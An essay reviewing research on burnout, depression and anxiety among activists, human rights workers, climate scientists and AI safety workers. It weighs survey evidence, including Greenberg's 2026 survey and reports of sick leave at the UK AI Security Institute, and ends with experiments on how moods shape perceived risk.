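Both burnout and depression can involve fatigue, poor concentration, helplessness and loss of interest. *Burnout or Depression* describes two meta-analyses that disagree about how closely they are related. Bianchi and colleagues combined 14 samples of health and education workers, totaling 12,417 people, and found a correlation of 0.80 between exhaustion and depressive symptoms. Exhaustion was more closely related to depression than to the other two parts of burnout. Meier and Kim combined 69 studies and found a correlation of only 0.55. Squaring these correlations gives a shared variation of 64% and 30%, respectively. The first result suggests that exhaustion and depression are largely the same problem, while the second leaves plenty of room for two separate problems.

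*Is it Time to Consider the “Burnout Syndrome” A Distinct Illness?* argues that burnout overlaps with depression. It cites a study of 5,575 people in which at least 90% of those classed as burned out also met the criteria for a provisional diagnosis of depression. That figure depends on the cut-off for burnout, because a strict one selects the people who are doing worst, and they would probably score badly on any measure of misery. *Influence of Burnout and Feelings of Guilt on Depression and Health* instead treats depression as a possible consequence of burnout.

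One traditional way to distinguish burnout from depression is that burnout concerns work, while depression affects every part of life. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* reports that critics find this too weak a basis for a separate diagnosis. It is especially weak in AI safety. An accountant who dreads spreadsheets can forget them on holiday, but a researcher who expects AI to kill her family will still expect it there. If she still feels terrible after two weeks away, the cause could be depression or the same fear she has at work. The safest course is to measure both conditions and not assume that a burned-out worker only needs rest.

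### Demands and resources

In 2001, Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of burnout, the job demands–resources model. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as long hours, upsetting material or conflict. Resources are whatever helps people meet the demands or recover from them, such as control over their time, supportive colleagues, useful feedback and a secure contract. In the model, heavy demands mainly lead to exhaustion, while a lack of resources mainly leads people to withdraw from the work.

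The model explains why the same workload can affect two people differently. Two testers might each have nine days to check an AI system for dangerous abilities. One can tell her manager that the plan is too big and drop half of it. The other works alone on a grant that runs out in a month, and is more likely to burn out. But the model is so broad that almost anything can count as a demand or a resource, so it is better for sorting possible causes than for predicting which matters most.

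### What burned-out activists blame

Paul Gorski and Cher Chen carried out several of the main interview studies of activists. In George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016), Gorski describes activist burnout as a chronic condition in which highly committed people become exhausted and can no longer take part effectively. Unlike the Maslach approach, this definition includes withdrawal. A nurse who turns up for every shift can still have an alarming exhaustion score, but an equally exhausted activist who kept turning up might not count as burned out under Gorski's definition.

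The samples are small. Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising interviewed 17 animal rights activists in the United States. They were 31 to 66 years old, 13 were women, and they included both paid staff and volunteers (Simpson, 2019, *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist “Burnout”*). To take part, they all had to say they were too worn out to be effective. Gorski interviewed 30 racial justice activists for another project, and *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements* (Gorski and Erakat, 2019) focuses on the 22 who were activists of colour. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had 12 open-ended questions about the symptoms, causes and consequences of burnout.

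Across these studies, activists blamed their burnout on pressure they put on themselves, hostility from outside and the way their own movements treated them. The pressure they put on themselves often came from a sense of duty that left no room for rest. Gorski told VICE that activists feel an urgent need to dismantle huge systems of power and burn out when change comes slowly. In a 1994 study that Gorski and Erakat cite, peace activists also described pressure from their own deep commitment. They are perhaps the nearest earlier parallel to people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

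Movements can make this pressure worse. One participant in Chen and Gorski's interviews with social justice and human rights activists spoke of a "culture of martyrdom". Animal rights activists similarly told Gorski's team that they were expected to put the animals before their own problems, and that colleagues called them weak if they were tired. One summed up the attitude as "nobody's paying me to cry, so soldier on". In a study of education activists, The Society Pages reports, participants felt guilty for looking after themselves and even for talking about burnout. If activists feel they can't mention being tired, each may conclude that everyone else is coping.

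Hostility from outside the movement, including violence, arrest and trouble at work, harmed activists, but they had expected it. The racial justice activists saw backlash and overwork as predictable and were far more shaken by conflict with people on their own side. Of the 22 activists of colour, 18 named the behaviour of white activists as a major source of their burnout, although no question asked about it. Thirteen of the 18 described racist or poorly informed views, nine said white colleagues talked but did not act, and nine said white colleagues took credit for others' work. One man's supervisor suspected him of misusing funds because he had flown to a conference a day early for a workshop. He learned that the suspicion came from information a white ally had passed on. Among the animal rights activists, eight of the 13 women partly blamed their burnout on sexism from men in the movement,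 and all the activists of colour partly blamed racism.

The subject is hard to dismiss because 18 people raised it unprompted. But 82% isn't an estimate for racial justice activists in general. Gorski recruited partly through the White Privilege Conference's Facebook page and asked people to pass the invitation on, so the sample probably included many people who already thought a lot about how white activists behave.

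*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* describes how burnout develops. Activism takes over the person's life, friends outside it drift away, and the work causes stress and cynicism until the person can't keep going. The participants also experienced an existential crisis and felt they had no alternatives. If someone believes the only alternative to activism is to let the climate collapse, taking a month off can seem indefensible.

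### What is missing from the interviews

Gorski and his colleagues interviewed only people who had burned out, so their interviews can't show whether the experiences those people described were less common among activists who kept going. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigners burn out, and 16 of those 20 say they felt guilty whenever they rested. If 64 of the 80 who kept going felt just as guilty, then guilt was equally common in both groups and wouldn't help predict who burns out. But if only 16 of the 80 did, half of all the guilty campaigners burned out, compared with about 6% of the others.

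People can also be wrong about why they burned out. An insult from an ally is easier to remember than two years of slightly too little sleep, and someone who left a movement after a quarrel has reason to think the quarrel was decisive. The interviews still help find causes that a questionnaire designer might never think of, but they can't establish how common those causes are or how much each one raises the risk of burnout.

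Researchers have studied activists who keep going less than those who burn out. Jordan (2022), in *A Labor of Love*, observed that researchers knew hardly anything about how activists persist, and asked activists about both burnout and their reasons for carrying on. Nah, in *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism*, found that activists at risk of repression felt guilty about self-care, and that some leaders hid their fears to avoid demobilising the movement. The same activists also said their work brought them wellbeing, which researchers could easily miss if they only studied people who had burned out.

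### Human rights workers

Surveys include people who are doing well. *Mental Health Functioning in the Human Rights Field* (Joscelyne, Knuckey and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 346 current and former human rights workers of 51 nationalities. About 89% had interviewed people for human rights work, 34% had witnessed violence, and roughly a fifth had been arrested. The survey asked about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a past event keeps coming back in memories or dreams while the person avoids reminders and stays on edge.

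On these questionnaires, 19.4% met the symptom criteria for PTSD and another 18.8% came close. Probable major depression was less common, at 14.7%. About 43% had minimal PTSD symptoms, compared with 28% of those who had faced direct threats or attacks. An earlier study of 70 human rights workers in Kosovo found lower rates of PTSD (7.1%) and depression (8.6%).

Joscelyne and colleagues then estimated how strongly each possible cause was related to symptoms, holding the others constant. Perfectionism predicted both PTSD and depression. PTSD symptoms were also worse in people who had more traumatic experiences at work and in those who saw their own contribution negatively, for example as pointless. Depression was worse in people with low self-efficacy, meaning little confidence that they could handle what life brought. Traumatic experiences at work no longer predicted depression once the model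 included the other factors. Years spent in human rights work predicted neither condition.

Part of the correlation with perfectionism may come from measuring ill health twice, a problem the climate scales share. One of the eight perfectionism items is about whether people's health is suffering because they put themselves under so much pressure, and anyone in poor mental health is more likely to agree. Feeling that one's work is pointless could be a symptom of depression as well as a cause. Joscelyne and colleagues surveyed people once, so it is unknown which came first.

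They measured burnout by asking only whether someone had ever taken at least three months off because of distress or burnout, and nineteen per cent had. Such breaks were more common among people with more second-hand exposure to trauma, such as from interviewing victims or reviewing evidence. Personal experience of threats or violence did not predict taking a break. For people who had witnessed abuses, the published estimate falls outside its own confidence interval, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

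These rates may be too high or too low. People who were struggling may have been more likely to take part, and the PTSD questionnaire did not measure whether symptoms disrupted daily life, which a diagnosis requires. But 178 people started the survey and did not finish it, some perhaps because they found the questions too painful. The study also had no comparison group of people in other jobs.

### Newer surveys of activists

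*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* also cites an estimate that burnout affects 50–60% of activists in social movements. Given the problems with burnout cut-offs, this figure could include anyone from activists who need a break to those who can't get out of bed.

*Burnout among disability activists in England* (2026) used the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which measures only exhaustion and disengagement. The 134 respondents tended to be more exhausted than disengaged, which is consistent with people wearing themselves out for a cause they still believe in. But most respondents had long-term health conditions and 74% had more than one impairment, so some of the exhaustion may have come from illness rather than activism.

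The best recent evidence on change over time comes from *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, which surveyed 151 environmental activists and volunteers in the UK and a comparison group of 90 other young people at the start, after six months and after a year. At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the comparison group but reported that climate change disrupted their lives more. After six months, their wellbeing had improved relative to the comparison group, but their climate distress had worsened. After a year, their wellbeing was still higher than the comparison group's, and their combined distress and impairment had fallen below its starting level.

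A survey of the same people in July 2024 alone would have suggested that activism makes people more afraid, but by January 2025 the pattern had reversed. A single survey of AI safety workers could be just as misleading, particularly among people who have only recently started reading about the danger.

The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the participants were already activists when the study began and only 127 of the original 241 answered the last survey. Anyone who burned out during the study and stopped responding would be missing from that survey. The researchers gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out, but this corrects only for differences measured at the start. In the study's journals and discussion groups, activists mentioned burnout alongside friendship and a sense of purpose. One wrote of feeling that they were never doing enough.

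### Climate scientists

Climate scientists are one of the closest parallels to AI safety researchers because they study a catastrophe that most of them do not yet suffer directly. Journalists have found a lot of anguish among them. *How climate social scientists are finding their way* (Hoffmann, 2024) describes a Guardian survey of 380 climate scientists, one of whom said it was sometimes almost impossible not to feel "hopeless and broken".

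*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024) found few academic publications, only seven of which contained original data. Three analysed letters from one project, and none studied mental disorders as such. In a survey of 92 scientists who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, 61% said climate change had caused them anxiety, grief or other distress, though only 21% felt this frequently. Some said it had affected where they chose to live (41%) or their decisions about having children (17%).

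A project called "Is This How You Feel?" asked scientists to write letters about their emotions. In an early set of 43 letters, frustration came up 13 times, and concern and hopefulness 11 times each. A later analysis of more letters found fear and anger more often, especially among scientists who wrote a second time. Hope also came up more often, but more of it was what the researchers called wishful hope, a desire for things to improve without much reason to expect it. The scientists may have become gloomier over the years, or better at writing about their feelings. The letters probably leave out scientists who didn't feel strongly.

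A study of 215 Lithuanian climate experts separated feelings about consequences, such as worry and regret, from moral feelings, such as guilt over one's own conduct and contempt for other people's. The distinction would be useful in AI safety too. A worker who dreads an accident and one who despises her employer for risking it may report the same amount of distress, but learning that an accident is less likely would comfort only the first.

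Many scientists coped by keeping the subject at a distance. One said he would not be "in very good shape" if he thought about it all the time. Scientists also described the strain of relentless criticism from politicians and the media, which they joked about darkly among themselves. According to The Week's *Stressed-out climate change scientists are suffering from 'pre-traumatic stress' disorders*, members of Congress denounced the climatologist Michael Mann over a graph of rising temperatures. So climate scientists' distress reflects both these attacks and the effects of studying a disaster.

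### Pre-traumatic stress

The headline of the article in The Week comes from Lise Van Susteren, a psychiatrist who applied the term "pre-traumatic stress" to climate scientists. She told Myers (2017), in *Climate Change and Mental Health*, that she had coined the term, that many people already suffered from the condition and that there were no studies of it yet. The people she described had vivid images of future suffering and a constant, gnawing sense that they should do more.

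In *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan* (2015), Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin introduced a questionnaire for pretraumatic stress, which adapts the symptoms of PTSD to future events. For example, instead of having unwanted memories of an ambush, a soldier might have unwanted images of one that could happen next month, avoid anything that brings the images on, and feel constantly alert.

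The researchers questioned 218 Danish soldiers before, during and after a six-month deployment in 2009. Soldiers with more pre-traumatic stress before they left tended to have more PTSD symptoms during and after the deployment, even when the analysis accounted for their initial PTSD symptoms and how much combat they saw. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Healing the Wounds of the Future*, images of the future troubled the soldiers as much as reactions to real events on the battlefield.

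The soldiers were in good mental health overall. Aarhus University's *New methods in the fight against post-traumatic stress disorder* reports that only a few became ill, and Berntsen said the questionnaire could identify people at greater risk but not predict who would develop PTSD. The study measured a tendency that most soldiers have without becoming ill, so it offers little support for calling worried scientists ill. *Is Climate-Related Pre-Traumatic Stress Syndrome a Real Condition?* describes climate-related pre-traumatic stress as one of several conditions that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are still theorising about.

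The soldiers also knew roughly when and where the danger would come. The main finding, that stress beforehand predicts symptoms afterwards, does not apply to a catastrophe that may never happen and that nobody might survive. *Mental Time Travel in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a closer parallel, survivors of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster who had "flashforwards" to illnesses that the radiation might cause. They too could not know when the harm might come, but they had lived through the accident, while AI safety workers are imagining something without precedent.

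The soldiers' questionnaire does suggest that surveys in AI safety could ask about avoidance. If a researcher has an unwanted mental image of an AI system escaping control while she is bathing her son, and she begins to avoid bath time, her reaction is something like the soldiers'.

### Which causes carry over to AI safety?

The PTSD rates of human rights workers are a poor guide to AI safety workers, most of whom don't visit mass graves or risk prison for their work. Exceptions may include protesters, who can be arrested for blocking the entrance to an AI company, and some testers, whose work can involve reading violent or abusive material all day. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* suggests that analysts with vivid mental imagery may be at greater risk from such material, but nobody has yet followed people from before their first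 exposure to test this.

Most of the racial justice activists fitted their campaigning around another job, and 88% of the disability activists did unpaid work. A salaried AI safety worker doesn't need a second job, but she may depend on the cause for her income, her colleagues and sometimes her visa. Doubting the work or admitting to exhaustion could then put these at risk.

AI safety workers could face some of the public hostility that contributes to burnout among activists. People who warn about extinction from AI can expect ridicule, and those who push for regulation can expect opposition from companies that have a lot to lose. This is closer to the experience of climate scientists than to that of activists who face the police.

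Conflict among allies is more likely to carry over to AI safety. A campaigner who wants AI companies to shut down and a researcher who works for one may each believe that they are reducing the risk of extinction and that the other is increasing it. They may also share a house or a group of friends. The racial justice activists found betrayal by allies worse than attacks from opponents, and AI safety workers are probably not immune to that. Sexism and racism can occur in any field, but interviews with animal rights activists can't show how common they are in AI safety.

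The strongest candidate explanations are guilt about rest and doubt about whether the work achieves anything. People can feel both without facing violence or poverty, and believing that everyone might die could make both worse. Joscelyne and colleagues found that litigation and direct aid were the only two of ten human rights tasks with no link to PTSD symptoms, and they suggest that concrete achievements or helping a particular person may protect people. AI safety workers rarely have either experience, and those who help to prevent an AI catastrophe will probably never know that they did.

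## How distressed are AI safety workers?

The best available figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, which he discussed with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The survey covered more than AI safety workers. Respondents worked on several causes, including existential risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

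### What the respondents reported

Greenberg's team gave people a list of psychological problems and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent ticked six. The most common were trouble switching off after work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties connected to their work (28%) or fear of their own or someone else's death (22%). About half (52%) said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

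The survey also screened for generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. Greenberg said very few people seemed to have either.

A tick shows that someone has a problem but not how bad it is, and Greenberg pointed out that the most common problems aren't necessarily the most severe. A researcher who lies awake most nights and one who sometimes thinks about work over dinner could both tick the box for trouble switching off. The median of six problems may also sound worse than it is, because the problems overlap. Someone having a bad month before a deadline might be anxious, exhausted, unable to switch off and guilty about neglecting her friends, and so tick four boxes for what is one problem.

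Respondents also decided for themselves what "burnout" meant. Greenberg said it could be anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. The 59% therefore can't be compared with rates from the Maslach inventory.

People report more problems when they choose from a list than when they have to think of them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg said that 22% had ticked fear of death, but only about 9% mentioned it when an open question asked what was psychologically challenging about their work. About 13% brought up loneliness or relationship difficulties unprompted. Answers to the open question are a better guide to how many people see these as main problems, and answers from the list to how many have them at all. Some fear of death is also normal. In the general population, Greenberg's team found people who think about death five times a day and others who go more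 than a year without doing so. It is hard to say whether 22% is high without asking people in other jobs the same question.

One question asked how hard the work had been on people's mental health, with no option for those it had helped. A couple of respondents complained, one because working on the problem had largely cured their hopelessness. Others said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the danger. A researcher who was in despair before joining the field and is now only tired could not have reported that improvement.

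The 52% figure has a different weakness, which is that respondents judged their own productivity. People with imposter syndrome probably underrate their work, and 60% of the respondents reported having it.

### How far off could the percentages be?

In her summary of the episode, Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80 people. Suppose all 80 answered the question about cutting back or leaving, and 36 of them (45%) said they had considered it. If they were a random sample of everyone in these fields, the standard error would be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 80), or about 0.056, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) would be roughly 34% to 56%. With 60 respondents it would be 32% to 58%, and with 110, 36% to 54%.

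The ranking of the most common problems doesn't mean much, because the gap between imposter syndrome (60%) and anxiety (54%) is about five people out of 80.

But the 80 respondents were not a random sample, and this matters more than the sample size. Suppose people who had considered leaving were twice as likely to fill in the survey, because the topic was already on their minds. If 290 of 1,000 workers had considered leaving, and 10% of them and 5% of the other 710 responded, the survey would get 29 responses from the first group and about 36 from the second. About 45% of respondents would have considered leaving, compared with 29% of all workers.

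The bias could also run the other way. If exhausted people ignored the survey, so that those who had considered leaving were half as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 62%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. A bigger survey would shrink the sampling error but not reduce this bias. With 10,000 respondents recruited in the same way, a true share of 29% would still produce a survey result of 45%.

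People who quit partway add to the uncertainty. Suppose 110 people started the survey, but only 60 answered a particular question, and 27 of those (45%) said yes. Among all 110, the true share could be as low as 25%, if none of the 50 missing people would have said yes, or as high as 70%, if all of them would have.

Greenberg also gave no separate figures for AI, so the total for all causes doesn't show what share of AI safety workers had considered leaving. If half the respondents worked on AI, a total of 45% could mean that 60% of them and 30% of the others had considered leaving, or the reverse. There is no particular reason to expect people working on different causes to react the same way. Someone who campaigns against factory farming has probably watched videos of animals suffering now, while most AI safety workers are imagining something that hasn't happened.

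So we can't conclude that 45% of AI safety workers have thought about leaving. But such thoughts would be fairly common even under the pessimistic correction for self-selection. If the true share were 29%, there would be only a 3% chance that none of a manager's ten randomly chosen staff had considered leaving.

### Sick leave at the UK AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on strain among staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models. Several employees had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had seen a professional counsellor, according to *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), an account of the report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Four people with knowledge of the matter attributed the strain to intensive testing before each new generation of models came out, and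 to the technology spreading faster than expected and rapidly becoming more capable.

Taking time off work is stronger evidence of serious distress than ticking an item on a checklist. But the report gives only "several" cases, not a rate. Five absences would be alarming in a team of 20 but much less so in a workforce of several hundred, where someone will be off with stress in most months. The report also groups leave with counselling, so it may count a person who saw a counsellor twice together with one who was away for half a year.

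Tight deadlines and frightening test results are difficult to separate as causes of distress because they tend to arrive together. A tester's busiest weeks come just before a company releases a model, which is also when she finds out what it can do. If she goes on sick leave a month later, she may not know which was responsible. It would help to look at how much leave testers take after a disappointing model, when the deadline was just as tight but the results were less frightening. If they took as much leave then, the deadlines would be the more likely cause.

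These absences also make Greenberg's finding about clinical disorders a little less reassuring, because people on sick leave are the most likely to have a disorder and probably the least likely to answer a survey about their work.

### What therapists and workers describe

Before the 80,000 Hours episode, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They said that the experience typically follows a pattern, often starting with a high. Rodriguez herself felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she enjoyed the ideas as much as good science fiction. The constant sense of emergency sets in later. Burnout follows after more time in the field, often in a cycle where people overwork, neglect their own needs and then crash. One survey respondent described swinging between frantic overwork and being so burnt out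 that they procrastinated. Some patients eventually become hopeless or nihilistic as they realise that the problem is harder than they thought.

This sequence may be accurate for the patients, but people who have the early high and then settle into an interesting job have no reason to see a therapist about it. Therapists' patients therefore can't show how typical the sequence is.

The therapists also said their patients feel cut off from other people. Friends and relatives think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. Disagreements within the field can be just as painful. Some patients can no longer relate to close friends who disagree with them about whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company such as OpenAI.

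Patients also find ordinary decisions harder, and agonise over whether to have children, how much to donate, whether to save for retirement and whether to stay in a useful job they dislike. Rodriguez thinks these are mostly the same question of how much of their lives people are allowed to keep for themselves.

*6 Non-Obvious Mental Health Issues Specific to AI Safety*, a post by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes patterns that the therapist found "highly specific to this group". The therapist thinks they arise because AI safety is an unusual field to work in. This may be right, but to show that the patterns are specific to AI safety workers, a therapist would need to compare these workers with other people who sought help for the same symptoms, such as postdocs or start-up founders. The therapist also altered every example to protect clients' anonymity, which is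 sensible but means that readers can't check the cases.

A newcomer to the field who commented on the same post had a more mundane complaint, about how people behaved. They had found the AI safety community much less supportive than the other technical fields they had worked in, and this had made them wonder whether to stay. They didn't particularly feel that it was up to them to solve the problem. This is only one person's experience, but they had other fields to compare it with.

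### The weight of extinction or an ordinary hard career?

In August 2026, people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the problems in Greenberg's survey have much to do with extinction. Bene, who compared the field with early-career academia, doesn't work in AI safety but suggested that it may simply have reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers. Bene accepts that the weight of extinction surely contributes. But people in the field also have a motive to prefer that explanation, because it flatters them by treating exhaustion as a sign of how important their work is.

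A GPT model found the comparison figures for Bene. The main ones are below.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
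| Low mood | 29% had hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

The academic figures come from samples of very different sizes. The figure on work–life balance comes from *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students, and the one on leaving comes from its later survey of 7,600 postdocs. The anxiety rate comes from a meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students. But the study of imposter thoughts covered 302 Australians, and the one on loneliness covered 222 people in Berlin during the COVID-19 pandemic, when loneliness was common.

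Several rows compare different things. A PhD student who is asked for her top five concerns has to name five, even if none of them bothers her much. The 54% of Greenberg's respondents who ticked "anxiety or worry" also can't be compared directly with the 17% of PhD students who had clinically significant symptoms, because people can tick that box with much milder anxiety. The 17% is better compared with the results of Greenberg's screening questionnaires, on which very few people seemed to have a disorder. Taken at face value, those results would make his respondents healthier than PhD students. The academic rate is uncertain too, because Bene also cites a figure of 39.3% for symptoms of anxiety disorders.

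The row on leaving is the closest match, and it favours Bene. Greenberg's respondents could say yes if they had only considered working less, while the postdocs had to have considered leaving. Even so, 51% of the postdocs said yes, compared with 45% of Greenberg's respondents. Greenberg's survey had only about 80 respondents, so the difference could easily be chance, and both surveys relied on volunteers. Nothing in this row suggests that working on existential risk is worse for people than being a postdoc.

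Similar rates don't prove similar causes, though. Nurses and lorry drivers might have back pain equally often, the nurses from lifting patients and the drivers from sitting all day.

Another commenter replied that academics have poor mental health partly because of low pay, too many PhDs and a lack of job security. The commenter argued that people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely, even though the field is comparatively well funded and doesn't have these problems. If so, something else must be contributing to their distress, and dealing with catastrophic risks is an obvious candidate.

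Bene answered that AI safety does have these problems, at least for people trying to get into it. Much of the field consists of training fellowships that last a few weeks or months, after which people must apply for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and 4–7% more recently. An applicant with a 5% chance at each of ten such programmes would more likely than not be rejected by all ten. According to Bene, 63% of past MATS participants applied for funding as independent researchers straight after the programme. About three-quarters of participants now continue into an extension of six to twelve months.

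Some of Bene's other evidence is weaker. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. The rest may have found steady work or given up, which would have very different implications. Bene also cites a MATS group in which 17% were unemployed five months after their extension ended. But that was three of 18 people, and the true rate for similar groups could plausibly be between about 6% and 39%.

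Bene concedes that some of the fellowships pay well. AI safety resembles academia more in job insecurity than in pay, and the insecurity may be worse in AI safety, since a postdoc usually has a contract for a year or more. Nobody seems to have published how many people in the field have permanent jobs, so it isn't clear how many this affects.

This reply refutes the argument that AI safety lacks the ordinary causes of strain, but it does less to explain why an engineer with a permanent job and a large salary still can't sleep.

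Some of what people said on the 80,000 Hours podcast supports Bene. The most common complaints in the survey, trouble switching off and imposter syndrome, could come from any profession full of ambitious young people. Fear of death was the least common complaint Greenberg listed. Rodriguez said she had always told herself she worked hard purely to do good, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to see her as a good student. Greenberg worried that people in a community that values hard work can end up competing over who can exhaust themselves the most.

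But both explanations could be true. An AI safety worker may find it harder than a postdoc to take Sunday off, because she may feel that she is risking her daughter's life rather than a little time on a paper. The stakes could therefore make an ordinary habit of overworking worse, even if nobody ticks "fear of death". Short contracts would make it harder still to stop, because she might also miss out on her next grant.

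A survey could test this by comparing people in similar jobs whose estimates of the danger differ widely. If permanent employees with a p(doom) of 50% reported no more strain than those with a p(doom) of 5%, while people on short grants reported more than both, job insecurity would look like the main problem. Greenberg's survey is too small for this. Dividing 80 people into four groups would leave 20 in each, and the 95% confidence interval around a result of 45% would run from 23% to 67%.

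The level of distress among AI safety workers matters in practice because, as Bene notes, a structural problem such as a funding shortage can be fixed once for everybody, while individual support costs more with each worker who needs it.

### Does hopelessness cause the burnout?

*Burnout, Depression, and AI Safety*, a forum post of mental health advice, does not blame short contracts or long hours. It describes people who take weeks or months off and then "continue to have exactly the same problem", and concludes that the problem was never overwork. It adds that if the cause is hopelessness about AI, exercise, meditation and medication are also unlikely to fix it.

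Greenberg's figures suggest that this can't be true of most burned-out people in his sample. At most 29% of respondents were hopeless, since that figure also includes people who ticked the box because of depression, while 59% were burned out. Even if all the hopeless or depressed respondents were also burned out, at least 30% of respondents had burnout without hopelessness, which is just over half of those with burnout. The actual overlap was probably smaller. Some people may be hopeless without admitting it, but there would have to be a lot of them for the claim to be true.

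People would also return from a break with the same problem if the cause were overwork. Suppose a policy researcher does the work of two people and takes March off. In April she returns to the same workload, plus a month of unanswered email. If she burns out again by June, that doesn't show she had lost hope. Halving her workload and seeing whether she recovers would be a better test.

Hopelessness may still explain a minority of cases, and time off could be the wrong remedy for those people. The respondents who felt better once they started working on the problem seem to fit this explanation, as do the human rights workers described earlier, who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress if they thought their contribution was pointless. But depression and burnout also make people hopeless, so hopelessness could be either a cause or an effect, as the post acknowledges.

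To tell which came first, the post suggests asking whether someone feels hopeless about other things too. If they feel hopeless about most plans, the hopelessness is probably a symptom. This question is sensible for most worries but works badly for extinction, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone within five years may see no point in a pension, a mortgage or a PhD because of that belief alone. A more informative question is whether they can look forward to things that an AI catastrophe is unlikely to affect, such as dinner with friends on Saturday. Someone who can't may well be depressed, and should see a doctor before trying to argue themselves into optimism.

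### Why the existing AI anxiety scales don't fit

Psychologists have written questionnaires about AI, but mainly for the public, students and employees whose jobs it might change. One of the best known, from *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Wang and Wang, 2022), has 21 items, each rated from 1 to 7. Eight are about learning to use AI, six about AI replacing jobs and making people dependent, and three about humanlike machines. Only the remaining four, about misuse and AI getting out of control, come close to the concerns of AI safety workers.

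A researcher might use AI all day, have no worries about her job and like robots, but be terrified that AI will kill her family. If she rated those four items 7 and the other seventeen 1, her average would be about 2.1, which would suggest hardly any anxiety. Wang and Wang call this group of items "sociotechnical blindness", a term for overlooking the part that people play in designing and controlling AI, so they class the AI safety field's central worry under the name of a misunderstanding.

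Scales of attitudes towards AI have a different problem. In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), Schepman and Rodway ask people whether they think AI is dangerous. Nearly every AI safety worker would agree, including those who aren't distressed, so the item measures opinion rather than distress. The climate scales at least include questions about lost sleep and unfinished work. Neither AI questionnaire includes questions about guilt over resting or being unable to switch off, two of the most common complaints in Greenberg's survey.

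## Does fear make a risk look larger?

People who fear something usually think it is likely, and a survey can't show which came first. Experiments can help because researchers can frighten some people, leave others calm or make them angry, and then ask everyone about the same risks. They have done this for more than forty years, mostly with students and members of the public who spend a few minutes on each question.

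A frightened man might think a burglary is more likely than his calm neighbour does. Or he might agree with his neighbour about the probability and still spend twice as much on locks. Fear has changed his estimate in the first case but only his choice in the second, so an experiment that tests for one effect doesn't show whether the other occurs.

### Bad moods and unrelated risks

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short, newspaper-style account of a stranger's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Readers of a sad story gave higher estimates than people who hadn't read one. The cause of death in the story made surprisingly little difference. A story about a death from leukaemia raised estimates for unrelated dangers about as much as for similar ones. A happy story lowered estimates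 for all the causes.

Johnson and Tversky concluded that the mood itself changed people's estimates. If the leukaemia story had worked by reminding people of cancer cases, it should have mainly affected their estimates for cancer, but it didn't. One explanation for the mood's effect is that people feel uneasy, don't notice that the unease came from the story, and take it as a sign that the world is dangerous.

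However, the effect of a bad mood on perceived risk also depends on the type of mood. David DeSteno and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, found that sadness made sad events seem more likely, while anger did the same for infuriating ones.

### Judging a danger by how much one likes it

Feelings could also affect judgments of risk through a mental shortcut that Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic. People judge how dangerous something is by how they feel about it, instead of working out the danger. Someone who likes motorcycles will tend to think they are useful and fairly safe, and someone who hates them will tend to think the opposite.

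Melissa Finucane and her colleagues (2000) tested in two ways whether people judge risks and benefits by a general feeling. They first asked students to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, and gave some students little time to answer. Students who had to hurry were more likely to see risky things as useless and useful things as safe, as one would expect if they were relying on such a feeling. The team then told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, though they had learned nothing about safety.

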